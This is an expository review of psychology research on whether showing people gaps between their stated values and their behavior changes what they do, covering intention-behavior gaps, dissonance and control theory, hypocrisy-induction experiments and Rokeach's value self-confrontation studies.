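# Can feedback on gaps between stated values and behavior make people act better?

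## What is a gap between values and behavior, and how can it close?

A value-behavior gap is a difference between what a person says matters and what the person does. Psychologists also call it the attitude-behavior gap or the value-action gap. Bickman (1972) gave an early demonstration in *Environmental Attitudes and Actions*. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) reports that 94% of the 500 people Bickman interviewed favored removing litter, but only 2% picked up litter that the experimenter had deliberately left outside the experimental setting.

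A person can sincerely want clean streets and still walk past a wrapper on the way to a train, so these figures do not mean that nearly everyone in the sample was a hypocrite. The interview was about litter in general, while the test was about particular litter at a particular moment. In *Beyond the cross-section*, a review of how researchers measure gaps between intention and behavior, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) warn that pairing a broad question with a narrow act makes them look less related than they are. For a fair comparison, both measures have to refer to the same target, action, context and time.

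Many attempts to narrow such gaps assume that people will want to close a gap once they see it. Step counters and weekly screen-time reports work this way, and so do experiments that lead people to feel hypocritical. An AI system that knows a person's goals and habits could also point out gaps in conversation. Whether this works depends on what causes the gap and how people respond to seeing it.

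### What people say, do and stand by

Suppose a father says that cooking for his family matters a great deal to him, but he orders takeaway six nights out of seven. Home cooking is one of his stated values, the values a person reports when asked. His orders suggest a revealed preference for takeaway, a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. If he added up what the takeaway costs, noticed that he spends the saved hour helping his daughter with her schoolwork, and thought it over, he might decide to cook three nights a week and order takeaway on the others without guilt. That would be his endorsed preference, one that a person still stands by after informed reflection. It differs from both his stated value and his revealed preference.

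Behavior is weaker evidence of what people want than the term "revealed preference" suggests. A man who orders takeaway six times a week may love it, or he may be too tired to cook. Stated values can also mislead, since it is easy to praise home cooking when somebody asks. Whether an adviser should go by behavior or stated values is therefore open to dispute.

### Three failures that look alike

A father who values home cooking may still buy takeaway for different reasons, and an observer who sees only the takeaway boxes cannot tell which one applies. He may have no plan to cook. He may plan every Sunday to cook on Monday and then not do it. Or cooking may conflict with something else he values, such as helping his daughter with fractions at the same hour. Reminding him that he values home cooking might move him to act if he has never made a plan. The reminder adds nothing if he already plans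 to cook, because he already agrees with it. If two of his values conflict, it addresses only one of them.

The demands of acting on a value help explain why some values never become plans. *Psychological barriers moderate the attitude-behavior gap for climate change* describes the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that attitudes have less effect on whether a person acts when the action demands more money, effort or discomfort. But acting would have demanded very little of Bickman's passers-by, so such demands can hardly explain his result on their own.

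Researchers have measured the Sunday planner's problem much more thoroughly. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, sort people into four groups by whether they intend to act and whether they later do. They trace the gap mainly to people who intend to change but don't, whom they call "inclined abstainers". The gap can then be measured as the share of intenders who do not act. Jekauc and colleagues report an estimate of 46% for physical activity. People with stronger intentions act more often, but many still fail to. In an exercise study that Conner and Norman (2024) describe in *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?*, 28% of people who scored 5 on a seven-point scale of intention got the recommended amount of exercise, compared with 51% of those who scored 7.

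People also move between groups. Jekauc and colleagues cite research in which about half of the variation in exercise intentions, and over three quarters of the variation in daily activity, occurred within individuals from one occasion to the next. The same person can follow through one day and fail another, so a single observation may be weak evidence of their character.

These findings show how well intention predicts behavior, but it takes experiments to find out how strengthening an intention affects behavior. Researchers report the results as effect sizes, which put the strength of an effect on a common scale. The effect sizes d and g give the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), while r is a correlation and runs from −1 to 1. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

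*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 randomized experiments that strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the untreated group on intention, but only about 64% on behavior.

Later reviews of health behavior found results on either side of that one. *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found effects of 0.64 on intention and 0.41 on behavior. It also cites a 2012 review by Rhodes and Dickau, limited to physical activity, that found effects of 0.45 and 0.15. As a crude ratio, the gain in behavior was between a third and two thirds of the gain in intention. These reviews included only experiments that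 had raised intentions, so we can't expect even this much change in behavior from feedback that doesn't change a person's intentions.

McDermott and colleagues found that programs that gave people feedback on their performance changed behavior less than programs that did not. The comparison is weak because the 29 interventions combined about five techniques each on average, and feedback may have been paired with less effective ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing people a gap will help them close it.

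People sometimes fail to follow through for mundane reasons. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. They also list missed opportunities, old habits and failing to track progress. None of these is a lack of conviction, so reminding people why the goal matters would probably do little to fix most of them.

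Conflict between values is harder to see in the data, because a study that measures one value at a time counts acting on a competing value as a failure. Still, Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, found that people whose goals conflict less are more likely to exercise when they intend to. Sheeran and Webb describe conflicts between what people want to do and what they feel they should do, rather than between two values, and note that these lead people to make excuses for indulgence. The father's excuse about schoolwork could reflect a real competing value or just be convenient, and he may not know which.

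### Two theories of why a gap might move people

In the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, two thoughts are dissonant when they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, gives the example of a man who cares deeply about animals and eats steak. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020), the theory holds that people feel discomfort when they perceive such a conflict. The discomfort drives them to reduce it and to avoid information and situations that could make it worse. Its strength depends on the proportion of clashing thoughts to fitting ones, with important thoughts weighing more. For someone who objects to the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner, the pleasure of the family's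 company counts as a fitting thought and reduces the discomfort.

Elliot Aronson revised the theory in the 1960s. In his view, its predictions are clearest when the conflict involves a person's self-concept, since most people believe they are good, moral and competent. Even a small lapse such as wasting water makes someone a hypocrite if they have urged others to save it, and few people can reconcile hypocrisy with their view of themselves. Dickerson and colleagues, including Aronson, argue that change produced this way should last longer than change produced by a good argument, because it directly involves the self-concept, whereas a better argument can always come along.

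However, the theory's classic laboratory results show people changing their attitudes rather than their behavior. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had people perform a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 came to rate the task as more interesting, apparently because such a small sum gave them no good reason for the lie. Since they could not take back the lie, they changed their opinion of the task.

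A large replication in 2024 tested a later version of this design with almost 5,000 participants in 19 countries. Buttlar and colleagues report that students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved toward the position they had argued for, more than students who wrote on a neutral topic. They also reported more discomfort and conflict, although that comparison was exploratory. But stressing the students' freedom to refuse made no difference, even though dissonance researchers had treated this condition as essential for decades. Defenders of the condition reply that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more, whatever the researchers had told them. The discomfort seems real, but the textbook account of when it changes people's minds has weaker support.

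Control theory, which has less to do with discomfort, came into psychology from the study of self-regulating systems such as thermostats. Carver and Scheier (1982) proposed it in *Control theory* as a framework for personality, clinical and health psychology. In this theory, a person compares their current situation with a goal, acts to reduce any difference they notice, then compares again. This repeats until the difference disappears or the person revises the goal.

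People compare their goal with their perception of their own behavior, and that perception can be wrong. *Self-directed coaching*, a paper on coaching methods, concludes that someone with a distorted view of his own performance will work toward the wrong target. The father who wrongly believes that he cooks three times a week sees no gap to close. The purpose of trackers and reports is to correct such misperceptions.

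Control theory also predicts that people who learn they have fallen short of a goal will try harder, while people who learn they have beaten it will carry on as before or ease off, as *Using Feedback to Promote Physical Activity* explains. A walker who aims for 10,000 steps and finds at six o'clock that she has taken 7,000 has a reason to go out again, but she would not have that reason if she had already taken 12,000.

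The two theories suggest different designs for feedback. In Aronson's theory, feedback has to cause discomfort and concern what sort of person someone is, while Carver and Scheier's theory suggests that an accurate measure of the person's behavior and a goal they actually hold may be enough. Neither theory predicts how a person will close the gap. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues note that Festinger never specified when people would prefer one way of reducing dissonance over another.

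### Five responses to a gap

Suppose the delivery company sends the father a monthly summary listing 26 orders. He can change his behavior and cook more. He can change the value and decide that home cooking was never that important. He can rationalize the gap by finding reasons why it doesn't matter or couldn't be helped. For example, he might tell himself that it was a hard month, or that the restaurant on the corner uses fresh vegetables. He can avoid the information by deleting next month's summary unread. Or he can keep ordering, still believe in home cooking, and live with the mild discomfort.

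Feedback on a gap is usually meant to change behavior, but the other responses are common enough to have their own research literatures. Buttlar and colleagues describe meat-eaters who persuade themselves that "ethical meat" does not really harm animals. Sheeran and Webb call people's motivated avoidance of information about their own progress the "Ostrich Problem". They note that few people monitor their household energy use or regularly check their bank balances, and they attribute this avoidance to a wish to keep a favorable view of oneself. If they are right, then when people can choose whether to look at feedback, it is least likely to reach those with the largest gaps.

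People also put up with some gaps for good reason. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues cite an older proposal that inconsistencies within a single goal, such as a vegan eating meat, push people to resolve them, whereas a clash between separate goals, such as being a present father and a productive scholar, leads people to look for a broader view that accommodates both. They also cite the suggestion that people use one way of reducing dissonance at a time and take whichever is available. On that view, a father who has a full refrigerator and a free evening when the summary arrives may cook, but if the refrigerator is empty and he has an excuse ready, he will probably use the excuse.

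The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of success. A man who stops caring about home cooking closes his gap completely without cooking any more than before. He may even be right to stop caring, if he finds on informed reflection that he was only repeating what his parents said.

### What "better" could mean

Acting better can mean acting closer to one's own values, acting more morally, or acting in ways that make one's own life go better. These often coincide. Dickerson and colleagues chose water conservation for their hypocrisy experiment partly because everybody already believes in it, even if not everybody practices it. In a drought, a swimmer who takes a shorter shower acts closer to her stated values and also helps her neighbors.

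Closing a gap can make someone act worse if the value is less benign. A debt collector who prides himself on toughness but keeps letting poor families off has a value-behavior gap. Feedback that closed it by making him tougher would make his conduct worse for nearly everyone he deals with, which is one reason to doubt that consistency is a moral good in itself. The father's case is milder. If he cooks every night but gives up the schoolwork and an hour of sleep to do it, he lives up to what he said and a count of cooked dinners would show an improvement, but he and his daughter may be worse off.

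## Does making people feel hypocritical change what they do?

Hypocrisy induction is a two-step procedure that makes people notice that they don't practice what they preach. In the standards step, people speak up for something they already believe in, such as saving water. In the transgressions step, they recall times when they failed to do it themselves. People who have just gone through both steps often behave somewhat better than people who have gone through neither. Researchers disagree about whether both steps are necessary and why the procedure works, and they have little good evidence that the change lasts.

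Elliot Aronson and his colleagues developed the procedure around 1990. In older dissonance experiments, people came to believe something after arguing for it, which doesn't help a health campaign whose audience already agrees with it. Aronson's group therefore left the belief alone and drew attention to behavior that contradicted it. Someone who has just praised condoms on camera can't easily take the speech back, and he can't undo the times he didn't use them. Fointiat (2008) argues in *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy* that the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to behave better from then on.

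### The condom experiments

Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, tried the procedure on college students. Dickerson and colleagues describe how it worked. Every student wrote a speech in favor of using condoms in all sexual encounters. Half delivered the speech to a video camera, believing that high school students would see the recording in an AIDS prevention program, while the other half only rehearsed the arguments. Within each half, the researchers reminded some students, but not others, of the times they had failed to use condoms.

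The study had four groups: students who gave the speech and recalled their failures, students who only gave the speech, students who only recalled their failures, and students who did neither. This design can show whether the combination has an effect of its own. If people change only when they feel hypocritical, the speech or the reminder alone should do little. The students who did both expressed a stronger intention than the others to use condoms more than they had in the past. They were also less inclined to deny their own risk.

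An intention to improve is weak evidence of a change in behavior, especially here, because the students reported their past condom use after the procedure. Someone who has just listed his lapses may remember using condoms less often, which would make the same plans for the future look like a bigger improvement.

In a follow-up experiment published in 1994, Stone, Aronson and colleagues measured what students did. After the same procedure, the students could buy condoms at a steep discount. Dickerson and colleagues report that 83% of the hypocrisy group bought some, a significantly larger share than in any of the other three groups.

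Eitel and Friend (1999), in *Reducing Denial and Sexual Risk Behaviors in College Students*, ran a similar procedure with 150 sexually active students but did not get the same result. Forty-five made a speech for a supposed educational video, then marked which of 15 obstacles to condom use, such as forgetting to buy condoms, they had experienced. Another 57 read a fact sheet and compared their habits with those of a typical student, and 48 did neither.

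At the end, the experimenter paid each student $3 and left the room, where there were condoms for sale at 10 cents each and a bowl of change. The hypocrisy group planned to use condoms 93% of the time, compared with 84% in the control group. But they bought an average of only 2.2 condoms each, compared with 2.5 in the control group. Eitel and Friend suggest that their result differed from that of the 1994 experiment because they offered one brand instead of 14. That may be right, although a student who sincerely wanted to change could still have bought the one brand.

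### Eighty showers

Researchers can't directly observe whether students use condoms, but they can observe them in a public shower, as Dickerson and colleagues did at the University of California, Santa Cruz, during a drought. A woman posing as a member of the campus water conservation office stopped 80 female swimmers, one at a time, on their way from the pool to the showers. She asked each swimmer whether she favored saving water, and all of them said yes. A randomization chart then determined which condition each swimmer was in.

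Twenty swimmers answered a short survey that reminded them of their own waste. It asked, for example, whether they always turned off the water while soaping up and whether they sometimes showered longer than necessary. Another 20 printed their names on a flyer that urged others to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group of 20 answered the survey and then printed their names on the flyer, which should have made them feel like hypocrites. The remaining 20 did neither before showering.

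A second experimenter waited near the locker room. When the first signaled that a swimmer had agreed to take part, the second went into the shower room ahead of the swimmer. She secretly timed the swimmer's shower, stopping her watch whenever the swimmer turned off the water. She did not know which group the swimmer was in, and she left her own shower running so as not to set an example of saving water.

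| Group | Mean shower (seconds) | Standard deviation | Turned off the water while soaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and flyer (hypocrisy) | 220.5 | 100.6 | 14 of 20 |
| Survey only | 248.3 | 146.1 | 14 of 20 |
| Flyer only | 241.1 | 104.1 | 14 of 20 |
| Neither (control) | 301.8 | 142.3 | 7 of 20 |

(For the flyer-only group, the paper's text gives a mean of 247.7 seconds and its table gives 241.1. No conclusion depends on which is right.)

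The hypocrisy group's showers were 81 seconds shorter than the control group's, a reduction of about 27%. Divided by the pooled standard deviation, that difference gives d = 0.66, which would be a sizable effect. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 1.30, so the data are compatible with anything from a negligible effect to a very large one. With 20 people per group, d has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. Small experiments like this one can therefore produce a significant result only when the observed effect is large, even if the true effect is modest.

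It is also doubtful that hypocrisy was responsible. The hypocrisy group's showers were not reliably shorter than those of swimmers who had only answered the survey (d of about 0.22) or only signed the flyer (about 0.20). A study would need nearly 400 swimmers per group to have a good chance of telling differences that small from luck.

If hypocrisy has an effect of its own, the survey and flyer together should do more than the sum of what each does alone. On average, the survey alone shortened showers by 54 seconds and the flyer alone by 61, which adds up to about 114 before rounding. Together they shortened showers by only 81 seconds. This shortfall may be due to chance, since the test for an interaction (a departure from simple addition) was not significant. Still, the figures show no sign of the extra effect that the theory predicts. The results for turning off the water while soaping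 are even clearer evidence against such an effect, since 14 of 20 swimmers did so in each of the three treated groups.

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that each step alone made swimmers feel hypocritical, but less so than both together. A swimmer who signs "If I can do it, so can you!" may remember, without any survey, that she often doesn't do it. A swimmer who has just said that she favors saving water may feel hypocritical when asked whether she lingers in the shower. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either no effect or a partial effect from the single steps would count as support.

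A simpler possibility is that any pointed conversation about showers on the way to the shower makes people think about saving water. The researchers doubt this because the flyer contained nothing new to the hypocrisy group after the survey, and a large sign in the shower room displayed the same advice to everyone. They concede that they can't rule it out. A person who stops you and asks questions is harder to ignore than a sign, and repeating a message may strengthen it.

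Which explanation is correct may not matter to a water company, because a short conversation led people who already agreed with the goal to use less water a few minutes later. But it matters to anyone deciding how uncomfortable to make people. If asking people a few questions about their habits works about as well as first having them urge others to save water, there is little reason to make them feel hypocritical.

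### Does it take both steps?

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that hypocrisy induction increased people's intentions and behavior compared with control groups. *Consistent or inconsistent?* (Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni, 2022) quotes the figure for intention as r = 0.35 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.46), from 19 studies with 1,127 participants.

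An r of 0.35 corresponds to a d of about 0.75, slightly more than the average change in intention in Webb and Sheeran's review. Behavior changed only about half as much in that review, so a d of 0.75 for intention is weak evidence of how much hypocrisy induction changes what people do.

The average may also be too high. The 19 studies had about 59 participants each. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect a true effect of 0.75 about four times in five, but an effect of 0.45, the bottom of the interval, only about two times in five. If researchers tend to publish experiments that find an effect, the published average exaggerates it. Including unpublished studies reduces this problem, but reviewers can only include the ones they find.

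Priolo and colleagues also looked at the steps separately and found that recalling transgressions could increase both intentions and behavior, even when people had not spoken up for the standard first. The standards step alone made no significant difference compared with a control group, according to Mauduy and Mange (2023), who cite the same meta-analysis in *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*. So reminding people of what they did seems to matter more than having them repeat what they believe. That is encouraging for designers of trackers and usage reports, which show people their own behavior without asking them to speak up for a standard.

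Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2023) came to a different view of the first step in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?* They compared 16 studies in which the standards step was strong with 19 in which it was weak. The full procedure had a moderate effect when that step was strong, compared with both control groups and people who had only recalled their transgressions, but its effects were weak or not significant when the step was weak.

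The two meta-analyses are compatible if people often have the standard in mind already. Someone who reads a list of his own speeding offenses hardly needs to hear that speeding is wrong, so a half-hearted reminder adds nothing. A forceful one might still add something, because it makes the standard harder to dismiss. The father with 26 takeaway orders could feel uncomfortable just from seeing the number. He might feel worse if he had spent the previous ten minutes explaining to his daughter why families should cook.

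But the comparison between strong and weak standards steps across the 35 studies was not randomized. Researchers who take more care over the standards step may also take more care over the second step, or choose topics on which people change more easily. The comparison therefore needs support from experiments that vary only the standards step.

Fointiat ran a similar experiment on driving rules with about 90 people on a French campus. People in one group each wrote an essay in favor of obeying the rules. A second group did the same and then listed their own violations. A third group worked out the arguments in small groups before each person listed their own violations, and a control group did none of this. The experimenter then asked for volunteers to hand out road-safety flyers.

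Four of the 25 people in the control group volunteered, as did six of the 24 who had only written essays and eight of the 24 who had gone through the usual hypocrisy procedure. Far more volunteered after the group discussion, 14 of 22. Fointiat concludes that the effect depends on combining both steps, but this rests on pooling the two hypocrisy groups, and even then the difference from the essay group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Most of the extra volunteers came from the discussion groups. Every group that held a discussion also listed violations afterwards, so the study can't rule out that talking together may have made people more helpful by itself.

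The choice of outcome also matters. Handing out flyers about road safety is a public way of making amends, but a driver can do it and still speed. Similarly, in many hypocrisy experiments people offer time to a cause they have neglected, which they can do without changing their everyday behavior. Fointiat also mentions a result in which the effect disappeared when people recalled many serious transgressions. If that is right, the procedure works best on people whose lapses are few or minor.

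### Discomfort or social norms?

Aronson's theory attributes the change in behavior to discomfort over a threatened self-image. Researchers can test this by giving people something other than their own hypocrisy to blame for the discomfort, which should reduce their need to relieve it by behaving better. Dickerson and colleagues recommended such a test, and Fried and Aronson published one on recycling in 1995. Students who had been through hypocrisy induction were less willing to volunteer for recycling when the experimenters had given them another explanation for their discomfort.

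That is the kind of evidence the account needs, but it comes from a single experiment. Priolo and colleagues could not determine whether the procedure makes people uncomfortable, because few studies had measured discomfort. Discomfort also may not be enough to produce change. In an experiment on environmental behavior, Bosone and colleagues made people feel worse without strengthening their intentions.

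The procedure does count against one rival version of dissonance theory. In the 1980s, Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed that people feel dissonance only when they have helped cause a bad outcome they could have foreseen. Signing a flyer in favor of saving water has no bad outcome, as Dickerson and colleagues point out. If the swimmers felt dissonance, it must have had another source. But the experiment did not measure dissonance, so this objection is only as strong as the claim that dissonance shortened the showers.

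A newer explanation puts less weight on how people see themselves and more on what others expect of them. On this account, the standards step reminds people of a social norm, the transgressions step shows them how far they have strayed from it, and they change their behavior to follow it again. If so, a stronger norm should produce a bigger change.

Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022), in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, tested this prediction with 80 white students in France. One group saw charts indicating that most students at their university treated French people of foreign origin fairly, a descriptive norm (what most people do). A second group saw charts indicating that most students disapproved of discrimination, an injunctive norm (what most people approve of). A third group saw both. All three groups then recalled occasions when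 they had avoided, criticized or stared at a foreign person. A control group saw no charts and recalled nothing.

The researchers then asked how long each student would spend handing out flyers for an antidiscrimination group. The control group offered an average of 10.5 minutes. Students who had seen one kind of norm offered an average of 25.5 or 30 minutes, depending on the norm, and those who had seen both offered 45. The students also played an online game of catch with three computer-controlled players, one of them black. Those who had seen both norms threw to the white players an average of 0.8 times before first throwing to the black player, compared with 1.2 times in the control group. Over the whole game, however, they did not give the black player a reliably larger share of their throws.

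These results fit the norm account, but they don't show that hypocrisy contributed. All three treated groups recalled their failings, so only the charts can explain the differences between them. Information about what other students do and approve of might have had the same effect on people who had not recalled any failings. The researchers also dropped six students who could not recall any transgression, which makes sense in a study of hypocrisy but means the results apply only to people who can name a fault when asked.

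Mauduy and Mange ran into the same difficulty in an experiment on school bullying with 191 pupils aged about 14. Some classes listed reasons why society disapproves of bullying, while others listed reasons why the adults at their school do. Both groups then recalled times they had stood by while somebody bullied another pupil. Pupils who had thought about the adults at school had the strongest intentions to defend victims, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.49 for those who had thought about society and 3.31 for a control group.

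Mauduy and Mange acknowledge that the norms alone could have produced this result, since no group went through only one of the steps. They add that Aronson's theory explains it just as well, because falling short in front of people who matter to us threatens our self-image more. So evidence that stronger norms produce more change fits both theories. Both may be partly right, since people learn much of what they expect of themselves from others.

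### What a failed replication implies

Much of the hypocrisy procedure's credibility comes from older dissonance research, and the 19-country replication described earlier raised doubts about that research. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested induced compliance, in which people argue against their own opinion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students in most of the 39 laboratories wrote essays in favor of higher tuition fees, which most of them opposed. Some had to write the essay and others could refuse.

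In the standard account, only the students who could refuse should have felt much dissonance, because the others could tell themselves they had no choice. Since the freedom to refuse made no difference, the students' attitudes may have changed for reasons other than dissonance. For example, thinking up good arguments for higher fees could persuade a student without causing any discomfort. The comparison between free and forced essays was supposed to rule out that kind of explanation.

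Defenders of the theory published replies, which Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones observed that students in the forced group rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they may have felt dissonance too, in which case the experiment lacked a proper comparison group. Pauer and colleagues suggested that the students might have felt free because modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary, and because people are used to making small choices all day, such as whether to accept cookies on a website.

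Sleegers and colleagues accept that students in the forced group felt freer than in most earlier experiments. But they found nine earlier studies in which forced groups had felt freer still, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. They are also wary of Pauer and colleagues' finding that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Students with firm opinions may feel less free when arguing the other side and also be harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. And among students who wrote a neutral essay, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less, which the theory does not explain.

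Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that the short task students did before the essay could have prevented the effect by making the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are nearly always in the middle of something, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby. If a brief task can prevent dissonance, they argue, people should hardly ever feel it outside a laboratory. They add that a theory can't be refuted if every failed test can be explained as an exception.

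None of this tests hypocrisy induction directly. Students in the replication argued against their own opinions, while people in hypocrisy experiments argue for theirs. The replication also measured attitudes, not behavior, and relied on a contrast between free and forced participation, which hypocrisy experiments seldom do. Sleegers and colleagues, who include Daniel Priolo, who also worked on the hypocrisy meta-analysis, say they set out to test one procedure, not to refute dissonance theory.

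However, the replication weakens supporters' argument that decades of dissonance research make the effects of hypocrisy induction credible in advance. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier studies in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. The average group had fewer than 17 people, but a study needs about 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology. None of the researchers had publicly committed to their predictions and methods beforehand (preregistration), and only two of the studies had public data.

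The same criticism applies to the hypocrisy experiments. Each group in the shower study had 20 swimmers, and the groups in Fointiat's driving study and the French discrimination study were about as small. A replication on the scale of the 39-laboratory project could give a much firmer answer, particularly if it included groups that went through only one of the two steps.

### How long the change lasts

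There is little follow-up data on Aronson's claim that change brought about this way outlasts change from ordinary persuasion. In the shower study, the second experimenter timed only one shower per swimmer, a few minutes after the conversation. In both of the early condom experiments, researchers contacted the students again after three months. Eitel and Friend report that the hypocrisy groups said they used condoms somewhat more than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 11 to 14 students left in each group, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect.

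Eitel and Friend's own trial had the most favorable result. Two months after the experiment, they interviewed students by telephone and combined their answers into a score for risky sexual behavior, in which zero is average and higher numbers mean more risk. The hypocrisy group's score fell from 0.20 to −0.56, while the control group's rose slightly, from −0.27 to about zero. The score of a third group, which had compared itself with typical students, also rose slightly. At that point, the hypocrisy group reported significantly less risk than either of the others.

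There are several reasons for caution. The analysis covered only 95 of the original 150 students. The hypocrisy group happened to start with the highest risk score, and groups that start high by chance tend to drift back toward the average, although this group fell well below it. Most importantly, the scores are based on what students told an interviewer over the phone, and students who had made a speech about condoms for the same research team had an obvious reason to give good answers. Scores on a test of the tendency to give socially acceptable answers were unrelated to the results, which eases this worry somewhat. But the hypocrisy group did no better on condom purchases, the only measure in this trial that did not depend on the students' word.

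In the bullying experiment, Mauduy and Mange asked the pupils about their intentions again after a month. Those who had thought about the adults at their school still averaged 3.66 for defending victims, compared with 3.34 in the control group. Pupils who had thought about society's disapproval, which is closer to the usual procedure, were now only 0.10 points above the control group, down from 0.18. When the researchers combined this measure with pupils' intentions not to stand by, the overall trend across the three groups was weaker than at first but still significant. Only eight classes took part, and each class went through the procedure together, so one unusually kind or unruly class could have shifted the averages. No one observed whether the pupils defended a victim during that month.

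The longest-lasting behavior change in this literature came from a simpler method, public commitment. Dickerson and colleagues cite 1970s experiments by Michael Pallak and his colleagues in which people who publicly committed to saving energy used less of it for six months or more. Public commitment resembles the standards step, which seems to have little effect on its own in the hypocrisy studies. One possible reason is that a public pledge commits people to future action, while a speech about condoms or bullying commits them only to an opinion.

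## Does putting people's own values in front of them change what they do?

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach tried a method called value self-confrontation, which is close to the reverse of hypocrisy induction. It shows people how they rank their own values and what the ranking implies about them, without mentioning any particular lapse. He expected people who disliked what they saw to reorder their values and then change their behavior to match. Some of the effects he reported lasted more than a year. Later experiments cast doubt on his explanation, and in one of them, showing people their own values was the least useful part of the procedure.

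### How the procedure works

Rokeach's best-known experiment took place in classrooms at Michigan State University. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the steps. Each student ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, salvation and a comfortable life, by importance in their own life, then guessed how Michigan State students on average would rank them. The experimenter showed the class the real averages for 298 students, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter remarked that these students apparently cared far more about their own freedom than about other people's.

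Next, the students said whether they sympathized with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in a demonstration. A second table grouped earlier students by their answers to the same question and showed how each group had ranked freedom and equality. Those who had demonstrated put equality fifth and freedom sixth. Sympathizers who had never demonstrated put freedom first and equality eleventh, and those who did not sympathize put freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights wanted freedom for themselves and were indifferent to everyone else's. The students compared both tables with their own rankings, then marked whether they were satisfied with where they had put each value. A control group only ranked the values.

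A student who thought of herself as fair-minded, and who had ranked equality fourteenth half an hour earlier, now saw that opponents of civil rights ranked it about as low. The experimenter never told anyone to rank equality higher.

Rokeach believed that people unknowingly carry many such contradictions. Dissonance researchers usually created a conflict, but he wanted to expose an existing one. In his theory, the conflict that matters is always between people's view of themselves and their performance, which is close to Aronson's revision of dissonance theory. He also thought values were a better target than attitudes, because a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values. If values govern the rest, changing one should change much else.

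### What Rokeach reported

Rokeach published the long-term results in 1971. Three to five months after the session, the 197 treated students had moved equality up their rankings by an average of 2.3 places, compared with 0.7 places for the 169 control students. At 15 to 17 months, the researchers could still test 176 treated students and 147 controls, and the difference had grown, with average rises of 2.7 places for treated students and 0.3 for controls.

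Attitudes to civil rights changed more slowly. After three weeks, neither group had become more favorable. After three to five months, the treated students had become more favorable, while the control group had hardly changed. That delay fits the theory that values change first and attitudes follow. Still, it is odd for a single class session to have a stronger effect after a year than after three weeks. The control group's attitudes also became somewhat more favorable by the end, so events outside the experiment probably contributed.

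Some months after the session, the students received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization, inviting them to join for a dollar. A second appeal followed about a year later. Over the two appeals, about a quarter of the 197 treated students responded, compared with about a tenth of the 169 controls. Since the letters came from the NAACP, the students had little reason to answer just to please an experimenter. The groups were eight to ten times as large as those in the shower study, large enough that a difference of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

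Joining an organization for a dollar is a small act, though, and it doesn't show how the students treated the black people they met. The control group is a bigger problem. The control students also ranked their values, so the difference can't be just a question-behavior effect, a change in behavior caused merely by asking people about it. But they heard nothing about civil rights, so the experiment can't show whether feedback on the students' values brought in more members than a good lecture on civil rights would have.

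### Which kind of feedback matters?

McLellan, Rokeach's doctoral student, identified three kinds of information in the procedure: the student's own rankings, the rankings of other students, and the experimenter's interpretation. He randomly assigned 300 white students to the full procedure, to one of three versions that each left out one kind of information, or to a control group. Four weeks later, he had them rank the values again. The control group had also seen other students' average rankings, but nobody had drawn attention to freedom or equality.

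| What students received | Students | Equality: places above control group | Freedom: places above control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rankings, others' rankings, interpretation | 56 | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Others' rankings, interpretation | 57 | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Own rankings, others' rankings | 62 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Own rankings, interpretation | 58 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The full procedure raised equality by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect. The version without the students' own rankings also had some effect, although the rise in equality was only marginally significant. The other two versions had almost no effect. An app that knew only one person's values and told that person what they implied would give roughly the feedback in the bottom row.

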